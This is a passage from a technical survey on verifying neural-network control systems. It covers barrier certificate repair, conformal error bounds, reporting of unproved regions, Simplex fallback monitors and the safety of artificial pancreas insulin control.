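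The method discourages collisions through its cost function but does not prove that they cannot happen. With a plant gain of 2 and a controller gain of 4, the stability proof allows a robot that starts 1 metre from its target to move up to 2 × (4 + 1) = 10 metres away before the first update. An obstacle 3 metres from the target could easily lie in its path.

### Repairing a barrier certificate

For a barrier certificate B, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use three conditions:

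- B(x) ≤ 0 for every state in the initial set.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(x′) ≤ λB(x) for every other state x, where x′ is the next state and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

Every run starts with B at or below zero, and the third condition prevents B from becoming positive, so no run reaches an unsafe state. In the one-dimensional example, B(x) = x² − 1 is a valid certificate. It is at most 0 on the initial set [−1, 1] and above 3 wherever |x| exceeds 2.

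Only the third condition involves the controller, so when the weights change, a verifier can keep the same B and recheck just one step of the loop. For u = −θx, the next state is (1 − θ)x, and the condition holds with λ = 1 for every θ between 0 and 2. This one certificate covers the whole range of weights found earlier.

Lv and colleagues deal with a different change, in which a new obstacle appears after deployment. The old controller may run into it, and the old certificate may still have B ≤ 0 there. Their method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the original controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it tries three repairs in turn:

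1. Keep the controller and recalculate only the last layer of the network that represents B. This requires only a linear program.
2. Adjust the controller as well.
3. Retrain the controller and certificate from scratch, but only for this box.

The program checks the conditions on a grid of points and adds a safety margin for the states in between. If no state is more than 0.1 from a grid point and the checked quantity changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, a margin of 0.2 is enough. A final check ensures that B does not become positive when the system enters or leaves the box. This check uses reachability analysis, so over-approximation can still cause a correct repair to fail it.

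If all the checks succeed, a system that starts from any state in the initial set will avoid both the old and the new obstacles for all time. The proof requires known equations of motion, reliable limits on how fast the functions involved can change, and sensors that locate the obstacle correctly.

The method repaired all 20 test cases, which covered five obstacles in each of four simulated systems. For one system, the repair took 68 seconds for the first obstacle and about 14 seconds for each of the next two. For a pendulum, it took 932 seconds for the first obstacle and about 85 seconds for each of the next two. A real machine would need some other way to stay safe during these calculations.

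Lv and colleagues report that repair was on average 17.3 times as fast as retraining the whole system. The average covers only three cases, with speed-ups of about 3, 22 and 26, because retraining did not finish within two hours in any of the others. After five new obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2 per cent less reward on average than the originals, which did not take the new obstacles into account.

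The size of the box also affects the result. For the third obstacle in two of the systems, the repair failed when the box's margin around the obstacle was only 60 per cent of the standard width. At 140 per cent, the repair required local retraining, which took about 400 seconds in one system and 860 in the other.

### Bounding the prediction error while the network learns

In some adaptive systems, the network learns to predict forces that the plant model leaves out, such as wind, and a separate controller chooses commands that allow for the remaining error. If that controller has a reliable limit on the error, it can keep enough distance from obstacles, and no one has to analyze the network's weights.

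Ordinary conformal prediction cannot supply this limit, because learning changes the errors over time and so they are no longer exchangeable. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation with Multi-Step Coverage*, use an online version that keeps correcting its limit q:

- If the latest error exceeds q, raise q by η(1 − α).
- Otherwise, lower q by ηα.

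Here α is the accepted share of misses, and η sets the size of the corrections. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each miss raises the limit by 0.045 and each success lowers it by 0.005. The limit therefore stays level only with nine successes for every miss. If the network suddenly gets worse, misses become more common and the limit rises until it covers about 90 per cent of the errors again.

The controller plans several steps ahead, so it learns whether a limit was right only after those steps have passed. Cherenson and Panagou therefore keep a separate limit for each step of the planning period and update them in turn. Because they cannot measure the unexplained force directly, they compare the plant's actual movement with the predicted movement over the whole period and calculate how large the force could have been at any moment.

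The result guarantees long-run coverage, which here means the share of predictions for which the limit holds, not the share of an initial set. The guarantee applies to any path the system takes, but only as an average over time. The misses could all occur close together, perhaps when the aircraft is next to an obstacle. To turn coverage into safety, Cherenson and Panagou assume that the controller can always find a safe command for the current limit. They also assume that the weights stay bounded and that the unexplained force changes no faster than a known rate.

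They tested the method on a simulated quadcopter with a network of 5,553 parameters, all of which could change during the flight. The prediction error stayed within the limit 98.77 per cent of the time, compared with a target of 90 per cent, and the quadcopter flew through a narrow gap between two obstacles. With learning switched off, the prediction errors were larger, which raised the limit, and the controller classed the gap as too narrow. A third version estimated the error differently. Its limit held only half the time, and the quadcopter crashed.

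The planned flight lasted 5 seconds, or 100 control steps, which is too short for the long-run guarantee to be of much use. Each of the ten limits could receive only about ten updates. If errors never exceed 1 and η is 0.05, coverage is guaranteed to be within 1 percentage point of the target only after 2,100 updates of each limit, which takes about 17 minutes at 20 control steps per second.

In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) also learn a model of unexplained forces during flight, but they give recent errors more weight than old ones when setting the limit. They combine this limit with a control barrier function, which works like a barrier certificate but restricts the commands. A hundred times per second, the controller chooses the command closest to the desired one that keeps the system safe for every force within the limit. They tested it on a 38-gram quadcopter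 in a wind of 7.6 metres per second.

The safety guarantee holds with a chosen probability and assumes limits on how quickly the forces and the motion can change. The system calculates a new error limit ten times per second, so the chance that at least one of these limits is wrong can grow over a flight, as it does for the conformal intervals in the previous section.

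## What should be reported and done when part of the range stays unknown?

When a verifier leaves part of the initial set unproved, its users have to describe the result to people who did not run the analysis and decide what to do with the controller. Most reporting formats leave out something important about the unproved part, which can lead to a poor decision.

### Five ways to report one result

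Suppose a tool divides an initial set into 1,000 equal cells. It proves 900 of them safe, finds counterexamples in 20, and reaches no verdict on the other 80.

| Format | Report for this example | What a reader cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Not proved safe" | Whether any run fails, and how much of the set is safe |
| Three verdicts | "Unsafe" | That most of the set is proved safe |
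| Coverage | 90 per cent | Where the other cells lie, and whether any contain known failures |
| Map of cells | 900 green, 20 red, 80 grey | How often each cell occurs in operation |
| Probability with confidence | "Under 2 per cent of random starts fail, with 99 per cent confidence" | Where the failures lie, and whether the sample resembles real use |

The algorithm that Clavière and colleagues used on the aircraft system returns a yes/no answer. For the whole initial set, that answer would be "no", although they proved 90.3 per cent of it safe. Their map is far more informative, but it has only two colours. Red marks every initial state that they could not prove safe, so a reader could easily assume that all the red states lead to collisions. A third colour would distinguish the states that do lead to collisions from those where the proof was inconclusive. Maps also become hard to draw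 when the initial state has more than two or three variables.

Counting "unknown" cells as "unsafe" overstates the danger. In the example, it would report 100 unsafe cells when only 20 have known failures. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) analysed a rover with one neural controller and one obstacle, using both their own method and the tool NNV. Over 2.5 seconds, their method could not rule out a collision from about 9 per cent of the possible states, by volume, compared with about 29 per cent for NNV. If those states were counted as unsafe, the same rover would look about three times as dangerous when analysed with NNV.

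Counting "unknown" cells as "safe" overstates the assurance. The example would then have 980 "safe" cells, although nobody has shown that 80 of them are safe. Bak and Tran's failed proofs often pointed to real near collisions, so an unknown cell may be unsafe.

### Proofs for a smaller initial set

A tool that fails on the full initial set may succeed on a smaller one, but this is little evidence about the controller. In the earlier one-dimensional example, interval arithmetic could not prove the loop safe for ten steps from [−1, 1]. It can do so from [−0.034, 0.034], because the computed radius then grows to only 1.96, just below the limit of 2. The verdict changes from "unknown" to "safe" only because the initial set has shrunk to about 3.4 per cent of its original length.

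Almost any controller with some runs that are safe by a margin would pass such a test on a small enough set. A report should therefore state the original set, the reduced set and the verdict on the original. Sasaki and colleagues do this for the pole on a cart, marking the result with an asterisk in CORA's table and giving the reduction in the text. Someone who copied only the tick mark would lose that information.

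### What a reader needs to interpret a verdict

- **Initial set:** the range of every state variable, including those that the analysis fixed at one value, such as the two aircraft speeds in Clavière and colleagues' study.
- **Horizon:** its length and what has to happen by the end. In simulations of the competition's unicycle problem, the car reaches its goal only at the last moment of the 10 seconds, so a slightly shorter horizon could change the verdict.
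- **Plant model:** the equations, the controller's timing and the behaviour of everything else in the scene. In the cruise-control problem, the lead car brakes at about 2 metres per second squared, so the proof doesn't cover an emergency stop.
- **Disturbances:** their limits, whether they can vary during a run, and whether they include sensor errors.
- **Tool settings:** the version, the error tolerances and the number of subsets. JuliaReach verified the unicycle with 21 subsets and became more precise by evaluating the state at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the last time interval.
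- **Arithmetic:** the number format of the deployed network, and whether the proof allows for rounding.

The tool's settings matter most when the verdict is "unknown", because readers need them to judge how thorough the analysis was. A sound proof holds whatever settings produced it.

### Refining the analysis or narrowing the operating domain

The most direct response is to keep analysing with smaller cells, tighter bounds or another tool. This leaves the controller and its permitted uses unchanged, but computing time can grow exponentially. It makes sense to search the unproved cells for counterexamples first, because splitting a cell that contains a real failure is wasted effort.

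Another option is to exclude the unproved region from the operating domain. The existing proof then covers every permitted starting state, but the system can do less. Under Bak and Tran's proof, for example, the aircraft system could operate only at speeds of at least 1,000 feet per second.

Exclusion works only for conditions that the operator can control or recognise in advance. An airline can set a minimum speed, but it can't prevent another aircraft from approaching from the side, where unproved cells are most common in Clavière and colleagues' analysis. The operator must also measure the relevant conditions and leave a margin for measurement error.

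### Handing over to a fallback controller

A machine can use an unproved controller if a trusted one can take over in time. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described such a design for changing control software safely while a system runs. *Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) set out the same architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

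A Simplex system has a high-performance controller (which may be a neural network), a simpler fallback controller, and a runtime monitor that chooses between them. The safety proof covers only the fallback and the monitor, so the network needs no proof of its own and can keep learning during operation.

The proof has to establish a recoverable region A, a set of states from which the fallback keeps the plant safe and returns it to normal operation. At every control step, the monitor predicts the state x′ to which the network's command would lead:

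- If x′ is in A, the monitor allows the command.
- If x′ is not in A, the fallback takes over immediately.

If the system starts in A and the predictions are correct, every allowed command keeps it in A, so the current state is still recoverable when the monitor rejects a command.

The monitor must check the state a command would lead to before allowing it. In an invented example, a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second, and its fallback brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. The wall is 51 metres away, so the state is recoverable, but the network commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared for the next 0.1 seconds. The car would then be 49 metres from the wall and need 51 metres to stop. A monitor that checked only the current state would allow the command, and by the next check the car could no longer stop before the wall.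 If the brakes also took half a second to respond, the car would need another 10 metres to stop.

In this design, treating "unknown" as "unsafe" is right. If the analysis cannot show that the fallback recovers from a state, the engineer leaves that state out of A. The fallback then takes over from the network earlier than necessary, but the system stays safe.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm. Their recoverable region is the ellipsoid of states x with xᵀPx < 1, where P is a fixed matrix. The network regains control only when xᵀPx falls below 0.1, about a third of the way from the centre to the edge. The gap between the two thresholds prevents the controllers from alternating rapidly.

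The network runs under Linux, separately from the safety software. Their monitor also treats it as a fault if the network fails to deliver a new command every 4 milliseconds. The margin is thin, because the longest delay in 10,000 measurements was 3.98 milliseconds.

Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction step to save computing time. They argue that their ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also ran simulations that started on the ellipsoid's boundary, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and the fallback recovered the system every time. As they acknowledge, such sampling can't provide an absolute guarantee.

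### How early is early enough?

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, measured how far ahead a monitor has to look. Their delivery robot follows a path and must stay within 1 metre of it. They divided the possible position and heading errors into cells, and kept a cell if reachability analysis proved that the fallback, starting there, would keep the robot within the limit and bring it back close to the path. The analysis took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback, although the state has only two variables.

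The recoverable region depends on how sharply the path bends, so Jäger and colleagues calculated a separate set of cells for each range of curvature. During the drive, the monitor uses only the states that are recoverable for every curvature the robot might meet in the next few seconds. This gives the main controller more room than a single region for all possible bends would.

The tests deliberately reversed the main controller's steering. The table gives the largest distance from the path in metres, for any version of the fallback.

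| Look-ahead | Simulation with the model used in the proof | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | not tested | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | not tested | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The columns come from different tracks, so small differences between them mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Looking one step ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs when the model was exact, but the same rule failed badly on the real robot. Jäger and colleagues attribute the failure to effects missing from the model and suggest adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to the analysis.

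Looking 15 steps ahead compensates for these effects, but engineers chose that number by experiment, so it is not part of the proof. With this setting, the fallback took control of the real robot 70 times and never broke the limit. If these takeovers were independent, they would show only that the failure rate per takeover is below about 4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

Jäger and colleagues also let the monitor choose between a slower fallback with a larger recoverable region and a faster one with a smaller region. In simulation with the exact model, the main controller strayed 0.44 metres from the path on average before a takeover when both fallbacks were available, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when only one was. On the real robot, however, all three violations with a ten-step look-ahead occurred when both fallbacks were available. An extra fallback can therefore give the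 main controller more freedom but also add another way for the recovery to fail.

In a final test, the main controller was a neural network that had learned from a human driver. With a look-ahead of 12 steps, the robot completed three runs on an urban track and never strayed more than 0.41 metres. The fallback took over about once per run, for at most about a second. This shows that the system works with a learned controller, but three brief takeovers provide little evidence of how it would handle a serious fault.

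The monitor used an average of 0.028 milliseconds of computing time in each 50-millisecond control period. The longest check took 4.13 milliseconds. Jäger and colleagues leave a full timing analysis to future work.

### When sensors misreport the state

A monitor can check only the reported state, so a wrong report can make it allow a dangerous command. If the error has a known limit, the monitor can require every state within that limit to be recoverable. In the braking example, if the measured distance may be off by 3 metres and the speed by 0.5 metres per second, a car reported at 20 metres per second could be travelling at 20.5 and need 52.5 metres to stop. With the distance error added, the fallback must take over at a reported distance of 55.5 metres instead of 50, even before the monitor looks ahead.

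No margin is large enough if the error has no reliable limit. The fallback controller may also rely on the same faulty sensor, so switching to it may not help. Jäger and colleagues' monitor has a similar weakness in its estimate of the path's curvature. Averaging over many points along the path reduces noise but can underestimate a sharp bend, which delays the switch.

Lin and colleagues studied how large such errors can get before a controller fails. In their example, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second, and a neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. The researchers measured the network's errors on test images, then assumed the worst error within a chosen limit at every moment. The controller was safe when the limit covered 99.68 per cent of the observed errors, but not when it covered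 99.7 per cent.

That percentage is not the probability of a safe run. If the camera took ten images per second and the errors were independent, at least one error would exceed the limits in 47 per cent of 20-second runs. The proof would not cover those runs, although most of them would probably still be safe, because a single large error is much less harmful than the worst error at every moment.

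Random testing can miss this kind of failure. Lin and colleagues simulated a rover with uncertain position and heading, using 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state. These runs missed many unsafe states that their worst-case analysis found, probably because random errors rarely all push in the same harmful direction.

They also showed how a system can act before its sensors become too unreliable. The rover saves energy by driving with its headlights off, but its position error then grows by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction. For each state, the analysis gives the longest time the rover can drive this way before it might reach a place from which it would crash even with perfect sensing. The rover switches its headlights on before that time runs out.

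Damage to the machine is a separate problem. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the plant behaves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. For example, a recoverable region calculated for an intact aircraft may not apply after it loses part of a wing.

### Retraining for easier verification

Engineers can also train a new controller that is easier to verify. Set-based tools work poorly on networks whose commands change sharply when the state changes slightly, because even a small set of states then gives a wide range of commands. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by passing a small set of states through the network during training, rather than a single state, and penalising the size of the output set.

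Their method trains two networks: the controller and a second network that predicts future reward. For the second, the quantity to minimise is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln(w),

where c is the centre of the output set, y the desired output, w the width of the set and ε the size of the disturbance to the input. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second favours narrow output sets. A larger η gives more weight to narrowness. The controller's training includes a similar penalty. Tools could verify the resulting controllers for input disturbances up to nine times as large as with standard training.

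The 2026 competition includes a direct test of set-based training. A robot has to drive around a square obstacle and be in a goal area after 6 seconds. The test compares two controllers that each have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but only one was trained on sets.

| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 412 s | verified, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 135 s, 640 subsets | verified, 22 s, 25 subsets |
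| JuliaReach | not verified | verified, 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result | verified, 33 s, 225 subsets |

Set-based training cut CORA's verification time by a factor of about 180, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved both controllers safe, so the controllers differ in how hard their safety is to prove. This is strong evidence that training affects how easy a controller is to verify, although it comes from one task and one pair of networks.

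A controller that is easier to verify may perform worse. In the one-dimensional example, replacing u = −0.5x with the gentler u = −0.1x means the computed radius grows by a factor of 2.6 over ten steps instead of 58. But after those ten steps the state is still at 35 per cent of its starting value, instead of 0.1 per cent.

The competition results do not show whether the set-trained robot loses performance in this way, because Sasaki and colleagues compare verdicts and computing times, not driving speed or energy use. Wendl and colleagues report better guaranteed worst-case performance, but average performance could still be lower. Lv and colleagues' repaired controllers earned less reward than the originals, though perhaps partly because they had to avoid new obstacles.

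Another cost is a narrower task. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, worked on a version of the spacecraft docking problem that no tool in the competition has solved. To make verification easier, they changed the controller and its training in several ways:

- They reduced each of the two hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20 and replaced smooth neurons with ReLUs.
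- They no longer gave the network its overall speed or the current speed limit as inputs, to make irregular paths less likely.
- They changed the reward to use a measure of distance that suited the planned proof.
- They started the spacecraft within 5 metres of its target instead of 150.

With these changes, Mandal and colleagues proved that the spacecraft eventually docks. The proof uses k-induction, which checks several consecutive steps from an arbitrary state instead of following the loop from its start. They also obtained a provably safe controller by training it together with a certificate, but several other reachability methods still failed. The permitted starting area is only 1/900 of the original, so another controller would have to bring the spacecraft to within 5 metres. They say they are still working on returning to larger distances.

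## How is this uncertainty handled in medical control?

In medical control, the plant is a patient. One example is automated insulin delivery, often called the artificial pancreas. It treats type 1 diabetes, in which the body stops making insulin, the hormone that lets cells take glucose out of the blood.

### The insulin loop

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. An algorithm uses the readings to choose an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. The insulin changes the patient's glucose, and so the next readings. In many systems the patient still has to tell the system about meals or request insulin for them.

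Doctors aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Levels below 70, called hypoglycaemia, can lead to seizures, coma or death. Levels that stay above 180 damage the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart over years, and levels above 300 can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The most urgent safety property is therefore that glucose never falls below 70.

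A configuration includes the patient's starting glucose, the insulin still active in the body, the size and timing of meals, and the patient's physiology. A verifier also has to allow for sensor errors, which can differ at every reading.

The pump can add insulin but can't remove it. The hormone glucagon could raise glucose, but Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, noted that no shelf-stable form was available for variable dosing outside research. A patient who has received too much insulin therefore has to eat or drink something sugary. Insulin also acts slowly. It starts to work after 20 to 30 minutes, peaks after more than an hour and persists for several hours.

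A fallback controller cannot remove insulin that has already been delivered. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) applies the Simplex design to a neural insulin controller, with a fallback that switches the pump off. Suppose a patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL and the insulin already delivered will lower it by another 50. Even if the pump stops immediately, glucose will fall to 60. A monitor that checked only current glucose would classify this state as safe, so the recoverable region has to account for active insulin.

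### Why the patient model is doubtful

Published models of how glucose responds to insulin have between 2 and 19 variables. Many verification studies use the Dalla Man model, which has ten. It tracks glucose and insulin in parts of the body such as the blood, the liver and the tissue under the skin. The UVA/Padova simulator combines this model with sets of parameters that represent "virtual patients".

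Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan point out in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* that the model has more than 40 parameters for each patient. Some may change over time, and some of the model's variables can be measured only with radioactive tracers. For most patients, the available data are noisy glucose readings and a record of insulin doses. Even if each of 40 parameters had only two possible values, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations to check.

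A simulated clinical trial usually runs a fixed schedule of meals on a limited number of virtual patients and reports averages, such as the share of time in the target range. This tests some of the variation between patients, but it can miss an unlucky combination of meals and sensor errors. The formal studies mostly search a wide range of meals and errors but use only one patient or a few.

### A proof for one night

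Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, analysed a simple controller that isn't learned. It switches between five insulin rates according to the sensor reading, and the lowest rate is zero. The study covers the following conditions:

- The patient eats a meal with 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate at the start and nothing afterwards.
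- Glucose starts between 120 and 160.
- Each sensor reading may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL, in any pattern.
- The horizon is 12 hours, or 144 control steps.

Choosing one of five rates at each of 144 steps allows up to about 10¹⁰⁰ sequences. Like the tool in the aircraft study by Clavière and colleagues, this tool follows every option that the computed set permits and merges sets to limit their number. The calculations took between 223 and 316 seconds.

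Chen and colleagues compared two settings of the controller. The second gives more insulin at every rate except zero.

| Requirement | Lower insulin rates | Higher insulin rates |
|---|---|---|
| Never below 70 | proved | proved |
| Never above 300 | unknown | proved |
| Between 70 and 180 during the last two hours | not met | not met |

The verdict is "unknown" for the usual reason: the computed set extended above 300, but no simulated run did. Chen and colleagues report a violation of the last requirement, a verdict that requires a concrete run as evidence.

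The proofs hold for one set of patient parameters and a simplified model of digestion. Chen and colleagues replaced the original digestion equations with a curve that differs from them by up to 0.03 units per gram of carbohydrate, and did not add this error to the computed sets. They consider the difference small and argue that the original equations are themselves only fitted to imprecise measurements. But the curve peaks at about 0.10 units per gram, so the error can be as large as 30 per cent of the peak. The proofs therefore don't automatically carry over to the original equations.

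An earlier study described by Chen and colleagues used the solver dReal to prove that a controller for use during surgery was safe over ranges of patient parameters, but it did not include meals or sensor noise. Neither study covers meals, sensor errors and variation between patients together. Longer time horizons also make verification harder. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) evaluates its insulin controllers over 24 hours, using a patient model with nine variables.

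### Searching real software for failures

Proof tools need a model of the controller, whereas falsification can run the actual software. In *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues used falsification to test about 900 lines of code from an overnight controller that was in clinical trials. The controller predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and then applies rules, such as stopping the pump if the prediction is 80 or lower and possibly adding insulin if it is 150 or higher.

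The search could vary 127 inputs, of which 120 were sensor errors of up to 20 mg/dL. The others included the size and timing of two meals and of the insulin that the patient takes for them. Out of ten properties, the search refuted eight. In some of these runs:

- the pump resumed normal delivery although glucose was below 70;
- the pump stopped for five minutes although glucose was about 400;
- glucose fell below 70 with the controller switched on, but stayed above 80 with the same meals and the controller switched off.

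Testing found no violations of two properties. In 750 simulations over seven and a half hours, the controller never added extra insulin while glucose was at or below 80, although it once did so at about 90. In about 700 simulations, glucose never exceeded 300 with the controller when it would have stayed below 180 without the controller. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues accurately report only that they could not find violations of these properties.

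These searches chose their inputs at random, so the zero-failure bound applies. With 95 per cent confidence, the first property fails in less than about 0.4 per cent of runs drawn in the same way. Real nights may be quite different, because sensor errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, while the simulation allowed any pattern.

The same assumption makes the eight refutations harder to interpret. Sensor noise was the most important cause, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not know how likely the harmful patterns were. They suggest estimating this before deciding which faults to fix. They also warn that the patient model leaves out the body's defences against low glucose, such as glucagon release, so it may be less accurate for hypoglycaemia, where accuracy matters most.

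In an earlier search, described in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*, Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues examined a different type of controller, which they modelled from published descriptions. According to Chen and colleagues, the search refuted three of about six properties. The three it could not refute concerned long periods of low or high glucose.

### Neural networks that predict glucose

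A learned component often serves as a predictor in the control loop. The controller uses the network to predict the results of various doses and chooses the dose with the best predicted result. Dutta and colleagues built such a system with data from 17 patients, each observed for 40 nights. One network predicts the average glucose level 30 minutes ahead, and others predict a lower and an upper limit. The controller searches for doses that keep the lower limit above 70 and the upper limit below 210.

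In 2,580 simulations of the controller, glucose stayed in the target range about 73.2 per cent of the time, with hypoglycaemia at a rate of 2 per cent. The limits are statistical, so the real value can fall outside them. In one set of tests, a second neural network trained on the same data took the place of the patient. Errors in the data could therefore affect both the controller and its test.

A network that predicts glucose accurately on average can still lead to dangerous insulin doses. Patients usually take a large dose of insulin when they eat, and glucose rises after the meal. If the network receives the insulin data but not the meal data, it may learn that insulin raises glucose. A controller that relied on this prediction could give insulin to a patient whose glucose is already low.

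Kushner and colleagues checked three networks for this fault. Each network uses the past 30 minutes of glucose and insulin data to predict glucose an hour ahead. The required property is that more insulin never raises the prediction if everything else stays the same. The check has three steps:

1. Make two copies of the network and give them the same inputs, except that one insulin dose is up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy.
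2. Calculate an upper limit for the second prediction minus the first, over all permitted inputs.
3. If this limit is zero or less, the property holds. If it is positive, look for a pair of inputs that breaks the property.

The permitted inputs included glucose levels from 40 to 400 and doses of up to 5 units.

| Network | Typical prediction error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46 mg/dL | refuted |
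| Separate first layers for glucose and insulin | 47 mg/dL | refuted |
| Same, with restrictions on the signs of the weights | 46 mg/dL | proved |

The prediction errors are almost equal, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the fault. In one counterexample, the patient's glucose had fallen from 81 to 43, and raising a single dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units increased the second network's prediction from 181 to 208.

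The first counterexamples contained unusual glucose patterns, so Kushner and colleagues repeated the check with 10,800 patterns from real patients. They found violations of nearly the same size. The violations were larger at low and normal glucose levels than at high ones. Only 6 per cent of the glucose values in the training data were below 70.

The third network passed because of its design. Along every path from an insulin input to the output, the weights multiply to zero or a negative number, so more insulin can't raise the predicted glucose. This proof covers every possible input but applies only to the network. The network could still predict too small a drop in glucose, and the controller might then give too much insulin.

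### An assurance case with gaps

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) presents one for an artificial pancreas with a neural glucose predictor. Its format makes gaps in the argument visible. For example, the case assumes that the sensor and pump are safe, and it leaves the claim about integrating the network into the whole system undeveloped.

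Bagheri and colleagues trained the network on simulated data from 30 virtual patients, ten each of adults, adolescents and children. Ten of these patients, including five of the children, had negative glucose values in the simulation, which are physically impossible. The researchers removed these ten patients, so the evidence comes from the other 20.

The network's typical error was 3 mg/dL, well below the researchers' limit of 12 mg/dL. They then checked properties such as "a large enough meal raises glucose above a given level". When they allowed the full range of inputs in the data, the network violated every property.

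They next tried narrower ranges and different thresholds to make the properties more likely to hold. A network with two layers of eight neurons satisfied five of the eight narrower versions they list, and a larger network satisfied seven. They found these versions by trial and error, so the proportions don't measure how reliable the networks are.

Such a verdict can depend on small differences in the glucose readings allowed as input. One property tested was that a certain meal leads to a prediction above 200. The smaller network satisfied it when all earlier glucose readings were exactly 180, but violated it when they could lie anywhere between 180 and 183. The larger network satisfied both versions, but for another property the verifier took 16 days to reach a verdict on it.

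Because the results changed with the network and the data, Bagheri and colleagues argue that an assurance case should specify the patient or population it applies to. They leave open how to maintain such a case for a controller that keeps learning.

### Proofs from 2026

More recent work proves safety over unlimited time by using simpler models or treatments. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu et al., 2026) presents an insulin controller designed from formulas instead of training data. It proves that glucose always stays between 70 and 180 for a patient model with three variables. The proof holds for any patient parameters within known limits, and the controller doesn't need to know when meals occur.

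The proof requires that, at the upper edge of the safe range, insulin lowers glucose faster than the largest permitted meal raises it. At the lower edge, the controller requests no further insulin action, and the body must raise glucose faster than the remaining insulin lowers it.

The second condition is hard to meet. In the paper's example, the patient's normal glucose level is 80 mg/dL, so a level of 70 is 10 below normal. At an average recovery rate of 0.028 per minute, the body raises glucose by 0.028 × 10 = 0.28 mg/dL per minute. The remaining insulin lowers glucose by its strength times 70, so that strength must stay below 0.28/70 = 0.004 per minute. The condition could never hold for a patient whose normal level was 70 or lower.

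The proof also requires errors in the estimated state to stay within fixed limits. Singh and colleagues set these limits at three standard deviations, but a normally distributed error would exceed them about 0.27 per cent of the time, or about 0.8 times a day with a reading every five minutes.

Singh and colleagues ran 300 simulations with the three-variable model, varying the patient, the meals or both, and glucose never left the safe range. They give three different peak levels for their standard patient (156, 167 and 170 mg/dL), all below the limit. These results agree with the theorem but don't show that its conditions hold for every permitted patient.

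Singh and colleagues then tested the same controller on a more realistic simulator with 13 variables. With three meals a day, the six virtual patients spent an average of 93.4 per cent of the time in range. No patient's glucose fell below 70, but all six exceeded 180 at times, so the guarantee did not carry over. One likely reason is that the simpler model delivers insulin straight into the blood, without the delay of absorption through the skin. They leave a proof for the larger model to future work.

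There are also formal proofs for antibiotic dosing by a neural network controller. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) prove in *Vancomycert* that the network's dosing never exceeds the upper safe level, however long treatment lasts. They verify a property of the network's inputs and outputs, then show that this property implies safety for all time.

Suppose, for example, that a drug's level must stay below 20 and falls between doses. If the network never gives a dose that would raise the current level to 20 or more, no sequence of doses can break the limit, so staying below 20 is an inductive invariant. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, 2026) similarly divides the proof for a drug-dosing network with five inputs, using a network verifier for the network and a theorem prover for the equations for the drug's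 level.

Insulin is harder to dose because it must prevent high glucose without causing low glucose later, and meals can change the amount needed at any time.

### What the FDA requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether an insulin system may go on sale. Its regulation for interoperable automated glycemic controllers, the software that calculates insulin doses and sends them to a pump, mainly requires clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic situations. The manufacturer must also specify which sensors and pumps the software can work with, and show that treatment stays safe if the connection to these devices fails. The FDA can require the manufacturer to collect more data after the product goes on sale, to detect rare harms.

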